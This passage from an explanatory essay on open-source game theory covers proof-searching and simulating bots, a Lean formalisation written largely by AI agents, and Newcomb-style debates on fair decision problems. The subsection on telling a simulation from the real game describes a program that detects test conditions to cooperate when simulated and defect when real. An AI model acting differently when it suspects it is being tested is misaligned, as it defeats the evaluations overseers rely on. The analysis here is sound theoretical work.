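Critch and colleagues think the results could apply to institutions. Two companies could inspect each other's policies and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. But companies with a CupodBot-like policy might be cooperating only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. Learning more about each other could lead them to defect. The argument for the signed statement is only suggestive, since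 it relies on a simpler proof of Löb's theorem that Critch and colleagues conjectured but didn't have.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but they couldn't prove it. A symmetry argument supports the conjecture, though it depends on an assumption about proof lengths. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, so the two programs should make opposite moves. DupocBot is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects. The symmetry would fail if statements about cooperation had shorter proofs than matching statements about defection, because the swap changes only the programs and not the proof system they use.

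Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, repaired this argument by building a proof system in which the swap changes nothing that matters. Their system adds two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom which states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They call the swap *transposition*, and the argument goes like this:

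1. Take any proof in the system and swap the two symbols throughout. The axioms of PA don't contain them, and the added axiom stays an axiom. The result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, and it has the same length.
2. A search for a statement within *k* characters therefore succeeds exactly when a search for the swapped statement does. If both programs in a game are swapped, both moves are swapped as well.
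3. Swapping DupocBot and CupodBot turns each into the other, which is the same pairing with the seats exchanged. If both had cooperated, the swap would mean that both defect, although the same two programs are playing. Mutual defection leads to the same contradiction, so one program cooperates and the other defects.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

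With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's designer gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1. This result holds at every *k*, while the results from Löb's theorem need a large *k*. It also means that DupocBot finds no proof within the limit that CupodBot cooperates, even though it does, and that CupodBot finds no proof within the limit that DupocBot defects.

The result is proved only for this particular proof system. Duclaux and colleagues designed the added axiom, the measure of proof length and the way sentences refer to programs to be symmetric between the two moves. Critch and colleagues had posed the question for a broad class of systems, and the answer could in principle be different in a less symmetric one.

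Together with the earlier results, this gives the following payoffs for the row designer when *k* is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Of these two, DupocBot is clearly the better choice for a designer, because it does at least as well against every opponent in the table and better against both programs that search for proofs.

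### Checking the results by computer

Such arguments are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone when *k* is large. If the program defects, the sentence "if I cooperate, the other program defects" is true because its first half is false. A short enough proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so the program defects.

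Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and came to about 159,000 lines. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, so it matters little that a language model wrote them. But the kernel doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs, so readers still have to. There are ten definitions, on top of an existing library of mathematical logic.

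More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves one fact that Löb's theorem needs. If a statement has a short proof, the system must also have a reasonably short proof that the first proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

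Lean has confirmed the outcomes for 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with itself. The other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be.

The difficulty arises when a program has to prove that another program's search fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof would have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound proof system. The search therefore fails and the program defects. So "this program defects" is true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer, even though it follows immediately from the search's failure. A proof that a search fails can therefore need more characters than the search allowed.

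This affects DupocBot when it meets CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the other program's text is exactly CupodBot's. That search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that the search fails. In that case both designers get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and its designer gets 3.

Duclaux and colleagues trace these cases to a question about consistency. For any number *n*, the system can prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows whether it can prove this in about *n* symbols. The logicians Friedman and Pudlák showed that such a proof can't be shorter than some fixed power of *n*, but that power might be small.

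The same question arises for PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited proofs exists, and Duclaux and colleagues supply one that uses the same limit for both of its checks, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with a copy of itself. If the required proofs are short enough, two of these PrudentBots cooperate, and so do PrudentBot and DupocBot. Otherwise, both pairs defect and the designers get 0. Using PA+1 solved this problem for the original PrudentBot, but Duclaux and colleagues explain that with limited proofs the only remedy is a larger limit.

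### Can anyone run these programs?

DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^30 texts of 100 characters. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to get through them all, and real proofs would be much longer than 100 characters. Oesterheld has raised the concern that this may make the search impractical.

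Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds in whatever order the programs search for proofs. If both programs begin with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they find it immediately and stop. More realistically, they could use the search techniques of existing proof software, which try promising steps first. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots could run this way on an ordinary computer, and left building them and seeing how much their code could differ as an open problem.

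This reply works best for programs that resemble each other. If designers have to supply the right proof in advance, they need to know roughly what the opposing program will look like, so they still need some of the coordination that CliqueBot required. They have more freedom than with CliqueBot because a proof can cover many wordings of a program, but Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how much the programs may vary and how quickly they can verify each other.

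The Lean work doesn't remove the objection. Duclaux and colleagues describe the searches as finite but computationally impractical, and they prove what the programs would do rather than running them. For many pairings they show that the outcome holds for every *k* above some threshold, but they don't calculate the threshold. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their theorems showed this kind of cooperation to be possible, not practical.

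Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof search. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulating programs can cooperate with each other, so designers wouldn't all have to choose the same method.

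## Cooperating according to a simulation of the other program

A program can run another program without understanding its code. This matters most for programs such as large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about such a network's output, but anyone who has the network can run it. The obvious way for Ben's program to use this is to run Anna's program with Ben's program as the opponent, then copy what Anna's program does.

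```
SimulateBot(other_program):
    return other_program(SimulateBot)
```

This works well if only Ben submits SimulateBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, so Anna's best reply is a program that cooperates. But if Anna submits SimulateBot too, her program runs Ben's, which runs hers, and so on, so neither program ever returns a move.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld breaks the loop by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking.

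```
GroundedFairBot(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return other_program(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose both designers submit this program with ε = 0.05. Anna's program cooperates immediately 5% of the time. Otherwise it runs Ben's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs Anna's again. Eventually one program in the chain cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that move, including the one Anna submitted. The chance that the chain is still going after 100 runs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, and each designer gets 2.

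Each run has probability ε of being the last, so a chain has 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, of which one is the real program and 19 are simulations. Ben's real program starts a separate chain with the same average length.

Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies DefectBot's defection. On average, DefectBot's designer gets 3ε and the ε-grounded FairBot's designer gets −ε, which is 0.15 and −0.05 when ε = 0.05. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore does slightly worse here than FairBot, which never loses anything to a defector.

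Anna might also try a program that defects only some of the time. If it defects with probability *d* against Ben's program, Ben's program defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, because it has to run the simulation and also see a defection there. Anna gains *d* by cooperating less often herself, and loses 3(1 − ε)*d* because Ben's program cooperates less often with her. Her average payoff is

2 + *d* − 3(1 − ε)*d* = 2 − (2 − 3ε)*d*.

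If ε is below 2/3, any defection lowers her expected payoff. At 2/3 she is indifferent, and above it she should submit DefectBot. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3. The two designers don't need to choose the same value. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, one of them can even choose zero, because the other program still ends the chain of simulations. The program with ε set to zero is SimulateBot.

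### The link to repeated games

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with many rounds, the well-known strategy tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that the ε-grounded FairBot does much the same thing in a single encounter. The program at the bottom of the chain of simulations, which cooperates without simulating its opponent, plays the first round. The program that simulated it plays the second, and the real program plays the last. Only the last round has payoffs, because the earlier ones are simulated.

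In the matching repeated game, play stops after each round with probability ε. A designer's average payoff in the program game is ε times the matching strategy's total payoff over all the rounds. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so with ε = 0.05 the average payoff is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is what DefectBot earned above.

Designers can translate other strategies in the same way by choosing a different opening move and a different rule π for responding to the simulated move. Oesterheld proved that the resulting programs inherit properties of the original strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. But the program sees only one earlier move by its opponent, so it can't use "win-stay, lose-switch", where a player repeats their own last move if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. It also can't use grim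 trigger, where a player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

### More than two players

The loop problem returns with a third player. Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben, and each program simulates both of the others unless it stops immediately. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues' formula gives the whole process only about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Raising ε above a half would fix this, but then the programs would mostly cooperate without simulating each other.

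A program can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, and copying that player's move. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everybody and each defector keeps 2. Defecting in this game punishes everyone at once, so the players don't need to know who defected first.

Simulation fails when the punishment has to target the right player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, Ben and Clara can each either give 3 to all three players or take 8 for themselves. Anna can leave their payoffs alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Anna's program simulates Ben's and finds a defection, it can't determine whom to punish, because Ben might be at fault or his program might be punishing Clara for a defection in its own simulation.

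Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling when the simulations stop. They treat a program's randomness as an input, a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02.

1. The program looks for the first number below ε. Here it is the third, so the program acts as if two rounds have already gone by.
2. To find out what happened in the second round, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with the first number removed.
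3. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs them all with the first two numbers removed. Their list now begins with 0.02, so they play their opening moves immediately.
4. It responds to this two-round history by whatever rule its designer chose.

All the simulated programs read the same list, so they stop at the same number and the tree never gets deeper than two levels. The program also sees everyone's moves in every earlier round, so it can use grim trigger, or punish whoever defected first. In the game with Clara, Ben gains 5 by defecting. If the others notice, he loses 3 because Clara stops contributing and another 3 because Anna takes it from him. They notice often enough to deter him as long as ε is below 1/6.

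Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs' average running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Most of the runs are duplicates. If the programs store each result and reuse it, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

### Which outcomes simulation can reach

The result depends on whether the real programs all receive the same list of random numbers. If they do, they all simulate the same history, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which says that simulating programs can reach any payoffs the players could produce together, including with a shared lottery, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, since the others could not reproduce those choices.

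Without a shared list, each program simulates the others using its own numbers, so the simulated histories differ. Oesterheld told Filan that one program may simulate a history in which a third player defects and start punishing that player, while its partner simulates a history with no defection to punish and cooperates.

Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces to show how a player can take advantage of this. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 (if three try, only the first two succeed), and the rest get nothing. Pirates can also hire a lawyer, and if at least two of them do, everybody gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this with probability at most 3/4, and one may detect it when the other doesn't. Whether they respond by defecting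 or by hiring lawyers, the first pirate averages more than 10. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs, although it would be with a shared list.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that no other design based purely on simulation can sustain cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can, so simulation can't achieve some outcomes that text matching can, although it tolerates differences in code.

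The loss doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does, so whether the moves are coordinated doesn't change the average payoffs. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem with private lists alone. Simulating programs can reach any average payoffs above 0 that independent randomising can produce, including the unequal split of 0.5 and 2.5 from the discussion of CliqueBot.

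Simulating the other program more than once can also help. In one two-player game, Anna has $3 and can keep it or send it to Ben, who receives double. Ben can then return $4 and keep $2 (fair), or keep all $6 (greedy). Suppose Anna's program runs Ben's once and sends the money if that run is fair. If Ben's program is greedy a quarter of the time, he averages $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always being fair. If her program runs his twice and requires both runs to be fair, he averages about $1.69, which is less than $2. She can safely run it twice because Ben's program has no need to simulate hers.

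### Treating programs that act alike in the same way

The ε-grounded FairBot uses the other program's text only to run it. It cooperates equally often with any two programs that cooperate with it equally often, however different their code looks. Extra spaces and reversed clauses, which make CliqueBot defect, don't change how often it cooperates.

Simulating the other program also makes it pointless to disguise the text. Anna could fill her program with friendly comments or paste in most of Ben's code, but this wouldn't change the move it makes when his program runs it, and that move is the only feature of her program that affects whether his cooperates. In the tournament that Oesterheld recalled, the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway. An ε-grounded FairBot would have copied that defection 95% of the time.

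Alex Mennen ran an early contest between programs with visible source code on the forum LessWrong in 2013, and Filan entered a later one on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The Manifold rules required short JavaScript programs, allowed up to three entries per person and disqualified any program that ran for too long. Many entries simply searched the opponent's code for a string that signalled cooperation. Filan thinks such checks were better than nothing under those limits, though he realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two helper programs that cooperated only with one's main program, and then bet on the main program to win. Recognising text was useful there because it identified who had written a program, which a simulation doesn't reveal.

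"Acting alike" needs a careful definition, because a program can use simulation to learn about another program's text. Suppose Ben submits an ε-grounded FairBot, and Anna's program runs it against a third program that cooperates only with one exact text. Ben's program copies the third program's move, so Anna's program can tell whether Ben's has that text. Cooper and colleagues rule this out by counting a program as *simulationist* only if it runs the others against programs that are themselves simulationist, or against the programs actually in the game.

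Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that nobody has turned this kind of robustness into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. Researchers can show that particular programs tolerate particular differences, but they have no agreed measure of how much difference a program should tolerate.

### Simulation against proof

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a FairBot that searches for proofs cooperate with each other, even though they use different methods.

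1. If PA proves P, Ben's program cooperates. This is what FairBot's code does.
2. If Ben's program cooperates, so does Anna's. Her program either cooperates without looking or copies his move, and both lead to cooperation.
3. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can establish this just by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. Ben's program finds the proof and cooperates, and Anna's cooperates too.

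Another program, by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against an ε-grounded FairBot, that statement is step 2, so the program doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The original PrudentBot would defect against the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε, which is 0.95 here.

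With that change, any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The proofs assume an unlimited search, so they don't show how long a real search would take.

### The cost of running the chain

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that the ε-grounded FairBot can take a long time to run. A smaller ε reduces the loss to a defector but lengthens the chain in proportion. At ε = 0.5, the chain averages only two runs, but DefectBot's designer gets 1.5. At ε = 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs, and DefectBot's designer gets 0.03. If each run takes an hour, 100 runs is a lot of computing, and a contest with a time limit might disqualify the program if its chain happens to run long.

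Filan also finds it wasteful for two such programs to keep calling each other when the answer is never in doubt. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler (the software that turns source code into something a computer can run) could recognise that the chain of calls must end in cooperation and that every later step only copies that result. It could then return "cooperate" without running anything. This brings back some analysis of the other program's code, but if the compiler fails to recognise the other program, the run is only slower, whereas CliqueBot would defect.

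### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3. Oesterheld told Filan that he isn't sure this is a mistake and that he thinks it is hard to fix.

Whether it is a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot depends on why CooperateBot always cooperates. Nobody should cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it. But suppose Ben knows the theory and chooses at random between CooperateBot and a second program, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Anna averages 1.5 if her program defects against both and 2 if it cooperates with both. She could do better by defecting only against the second program, so Ben would need a third program to check for that, and a fourth to check for defection against the third. With enough of these layers, there is good reason to suspect that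 another program will check how a program treats CooperateBot.

Filan answers that real contests contain many programs by people who haven't thought so hard, and that a good program should exploit them. Oesterheld accepts this for tournaments. He suggests adding a check that makes the program defect against any opponent that never reads the other program's code, though he regards this check as a trick rather than a principled solution.

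Simulation offers no clean way to find out whether the other program would still cooperate if one's own program defected. Running it against DefectBot shows only how it treats DefectBot, and adds a second simulation, so the runs can start multiplying again. A player in a repeated game can defect once in round 20 and watch what happens, but a program in a one-shot game has only one move. Giving up 1 point against CooperateBot seems tolerable when the other designers know what they are doing, but less so when many entries are careless.

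### Telling a simulation from the real game

The method would fail if Anna's program could detect when Ben's was simulating it. Anna's program would then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

Within the model, Anna's program can't distinguish Ben's simulation from the real game. When Ben's program runs Anna's, it gives her program Ben's source code as input, which is exactly what her program receives in the real game. Because the inputs are identical, her program has the same chance of defecting in both. The longer lists in Cooper and colleagues' version don't help her either, because her program can use them to work out how many imaginary rounds came before it but not whether any come after. Players in a repeated game with a random ending likewise don't know which round is the last.

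The protection weakens when the random numbers can run out. Designers without a shared list could create one by each putting a random seed in their program and combining the seeds, so that nobody controls the result. But a seed of fixed length can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a longest possible history. A program that found it was at the end of that history would know that nobody was simulating it, and could defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, working this out would take too much computation, and the situation would arise too rarely for a program to gain much from it.

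Outside the model, a program might detect a clock, a missing network connection or some other sign that it is being tested, and the argument from identical inputs would no longer apply. A program could also return no move when another program runs it. Cooper and colleagues' theorems do not cover programs that stall on purpose. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows for a rule that counts a failure to answer as defection. This rule would remove the reason to stall, but somebody would have to enforce a time limit.

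## Predictors that judge an agent by its decision theory

An ε-grounded FairBot finds out only what move the other program makes. Anyone who reads the code can also find out how the program chooses its move, and can reward or punish it for that. Suppose Ben's program cooperates with every program that reasons by FDT and defects against every program that reasons by CDT, whatever moves they make. If Anna submits a CDT program, she gets at most 0, even if she adds a line that binds it to cooperate.

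Causal decision theorists have long made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, that it punishes agents for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this argument to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1981. If they are right, the wealth of agents who take one box is no evidence of how well they choose.

### Three ways to fill box B

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what this particular agent will do. She could instead look for a label, such as the line "FDT" at the top of the agent's code, and put the million in box B for every agent that has it. Or she could base her prediction on how other members of the agent's class have chosen. In an example from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to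 take both. Suppose she fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English player.

| How the predictor fills box B | Agent takes only box B | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| By forecasting this agent's act, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |
| By label or class, and the agent is in the favoured class | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| By label or class, and the agent is not in the favoured class | $0 | $1,000 |

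When the predictor predicts the player's choice, taking one box earns $979,000 more on average than taking both. When she judges players by label or class, taking one box costs everyone $1,000, and being in the favoured class is worth $1,000,000. If she favours Scots, for example, a Scot who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, while an English player who takes only box B gets nothing.

A predictor who judges players only by their class can still be right about most of them. Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, and 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box. If she predicts that every Scot will take one box and every English player will take both, she is right about 90% of the players. Those who take one box average $900,000, and those who take both average $101,000. These results resemble those of the standard problem, but every player who took one box would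 have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a medical problem with the same structure. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers die of cancer more often, but quitting wouldn't save any of them. A CDT agent would therefore refuse to bind itself not to smoke, although it would bind itself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A Scot would also gain nothing by binding himself to take one box, since the predictor only looks at his nationality.

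Unlike a label, a class record depends on what members of the class do. If the predictor keeps updating her figures, Scots who take both boxes will eventually reduce what later Scots can win. The record is also a better guide to an individual's choice when the members of the class are more alike. If the members are all copies of one deterministic program with the same input, no copy can take both boxes while the others take one, so the record is as good as a forecast. Agents that share only a decision theory are less alike, because they can have different goals and beliefs.

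### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box. The problem would be unfair if she scanned an agent's brain, found that the agent followed CDT and left box B empty for that reason. They argue that agents control what they choose, but may not control which procedure they run.

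Yudkowsky had set out a stricter version of the idea in 2010, while developing TDT. It requires that the payoffs can be explained step by step without referring to anything about the agent except its choices in the problem, including those it has yet to make. The agent's name, age, genes and algorithm must be irrelevant. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem doesn't quite meet this requirement, because a footnote adds that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Two agents who both take only box B can therefore get different amounts.

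This restricts only what a predictor may reward, so she may still know how the agent decides. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that situations like Newcomb's problem arise whenever others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do. They describe programmers who know an AI system's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The programmers study how the system decides, but they respond only to what they expect it to do.

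A causal decision theorist can use a narrower standard, and count a problem as fair only if the payoffs depend on acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent can do better than a CDT agent on problems that meet the standard.

Every decision theory loses on some unfair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible theory, but its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes the general point that any theory does worse than some other theory in a problem that rewards agents simply for using that other theory. Such problems are still raised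 as objections. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) includes the objection that followers of functional decision theory (FDT) would be no better off if the government tortured everyone who believed in it. A reply on the same page is that anyone can invent such a world for any theory. That reply seems right, since the torture has nothing to do with what FDT recommends.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for cases where a CDT agent loses money when it could have walked away without loss. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A CDT buyer treats the contents as fixed. Whatever he believes about the seller's prediction, he must think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing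 $3, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 on average by buying it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses $0.25 on average. This loss is better evidence against CDT than a loss to a predictor who punishes CDT agents, because the seller fills the boxes based on what she predicts he will buy, not on which theory he follows, and he could have bought nothing.

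### The "problematic problems"

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two problems that look fair but on which TDT does worse than other decision theories. For contrast, it begins with an openly unfair problem, in which the predictor leaves box B empty if she detects that the agent is running TDT.

In Problem 1, a truthful predictor called Omega prepares the usual two boxes. Before the player enters, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, no matter who the player is. Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the agent takes both. Omega tells the player all this.

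1. A TDT player knows that the simulated agent will choose as it does. Taking both boxes would mean that box B is empty, for a total of $1,000. Taking only box B would mean that it is full. The player therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000.
2. A CDT player can follow this reasoning and conclude that box B is full. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.
3. Any other player that isn't running TDT can do the same.

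The gap can be much larger than $1,000. If Omega puts $999,000 in box A, a TDT player still takes only box B and gets $1,000,000, while everyone else gets $1,999,000.

In Problem 2, there are ten numbered boxes, and the player may take only one. Omega runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts $1,000,000 in the box the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing uniformly at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. All the boxes are then tied, so any other player can work out that the money is in box 1. With 100 boxes, a TDT agent's chance falls to 1%.

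The post argues that these problems are as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the prize depends only on which boxes the player takes and Omega never checks what kind of agent the player is.

One commenter replied that the problems still single out TDT, only less openly. TDT-prime, a hypothetical program that differs from TDT only in an irrelevant detail, could use that detail to recognise that Omega simulated a different program, then take both boxes and win. Another commenter pointed out that players have different information, since every agent except a TDT agent knows that it isn't the one in the simulation. A TDT agent lacks this knowledge because of what it is rather than anything it chooses, and Yudkowsky's definition of fairness doesn't rule this out.

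A third commenter made Omega treat the two theories alike by having it toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. Box B is empty if Omega simulates the CDT agent, which takes both boxes, and full if it simulates the TDT agent, which takes only box B. A TDT player still averages less than a CDT player, $500,000 compared with $501,000. (The commenter wrote $500,500 for the CDT player, but that player always gets the $1,000 in box A.)

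One reply is that this is a poor reason to prefer CDT. The table shows how an agent's average payoff depends on what its own theory and the other theory recommend.

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Own theory takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Own theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

An agent is $499,000 better off if its own theory recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT's recommendation to take both boxes costs both kinds of agent about half a million dollars. A CDT agent finishes $1,000 ahead only because TDT recommended one box when Omega simulated it.

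Commenters also discussed whether TDT agents could escape Problem 1 by noticing small differences from the simulated agent. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment containing their names, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box, since she can't tell herself apart from the simulated agent. Bob can see that he is not that agent, so he can take both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, Alice and Bob each read a program that differs from their own only in a comment. Their situations match, so they can still cooperate.

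The post's author doubted that this would work in general. Programs that learn to tell themselves apart might become CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies, and each version of TDT would still lose when Omega simulated that exact version. Another commenter noted that Omega might reveal only that the simulated agent uses TDT, in which case Bob couldn't rule out being that agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, while agents that use other decision theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that uses a copy of the CDT agent. But they don't know a principled way to convert every such problem into its counterpart.

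A problem can pay every player the same amount for the same act without giving every player the same options. In Problem 1, a TDT agent in effect chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000, while everyone else chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If we fix this by requiring that all players have the same options, a causal decision theorist can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. There, an agent that the predictor expects to take both boxes finds box B empty and can only choose between nothing and $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether the contents of box B count as depending on the agent's choice, and therefore about whether the agent had the option of getting the million.

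A theory should still do as well as it can in an unfair problem. One commenter imagined a version of Newcomb's problem that pays CDT agents a billion dollars just for turning up. A TDT agent can't get the billion, but it should get $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill thinks the claim that FDT does best on fair problems is a weak argument when nobody can define fair problems or explain why they matter. He also thinks it begs the question, because supporters of each theory calculate expected payoffs differently and so disagree about which theory does best even in the classic cases.

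MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English raises a separate problem for FDT. A predictor who knows only a player's nationality isn't running the player's decision procedure or anything like it, so FDT would seem to treat the link between choice and prediction as only a statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill considers this a serious drawback, because the intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept the result. Demski's suggestion seems correct when the predictor looks only at nationality, since taking one box then costs a player $1,000 and gains nothing.

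MacAskill's next objection is harder to answer. He argues that a tiny change can switch FDT's advice, which he finds implausible. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also, by a separate route, causes money to appear in box B. The link is statistical, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because somebody examines the condition, infers that the player will take one box and fills box B. This looks like a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can construct a series of cases between these two in which the person filling the box understands less and less of what they are doing, and FDT's advice has to switch somewhere in the series.

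He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same calculation and only write the answer differently, but if it means "negative", they do different calculations. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right. Demski replies that other decision theories face this difficulty too, and that UDT at least has a clear standard of success, which is to get the highest expected payoff according to the agent's initial beliefs.

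MacAskill aims this argument at FDT, but it also affects the definition of a fair problem. A rule against judging agents by their procedure isn't much use if nobody can say which procedure an agent runs. The difficulty is smaller for two of the other meanings of "type", because there is a fact about whether two files match, and about whether two programs make the same moves against a given list of opponents.

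MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess acts and dispositions separately. Defecting can then be the right act even if a cooperative disposition is the right one to have, for example because others can tell what kind of person someone is. This accounts for predictors who respond to type without claiming that the cooperative act is itself rational. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the wider dispute between FDT's critics and defenders as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

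### Responding to dependence

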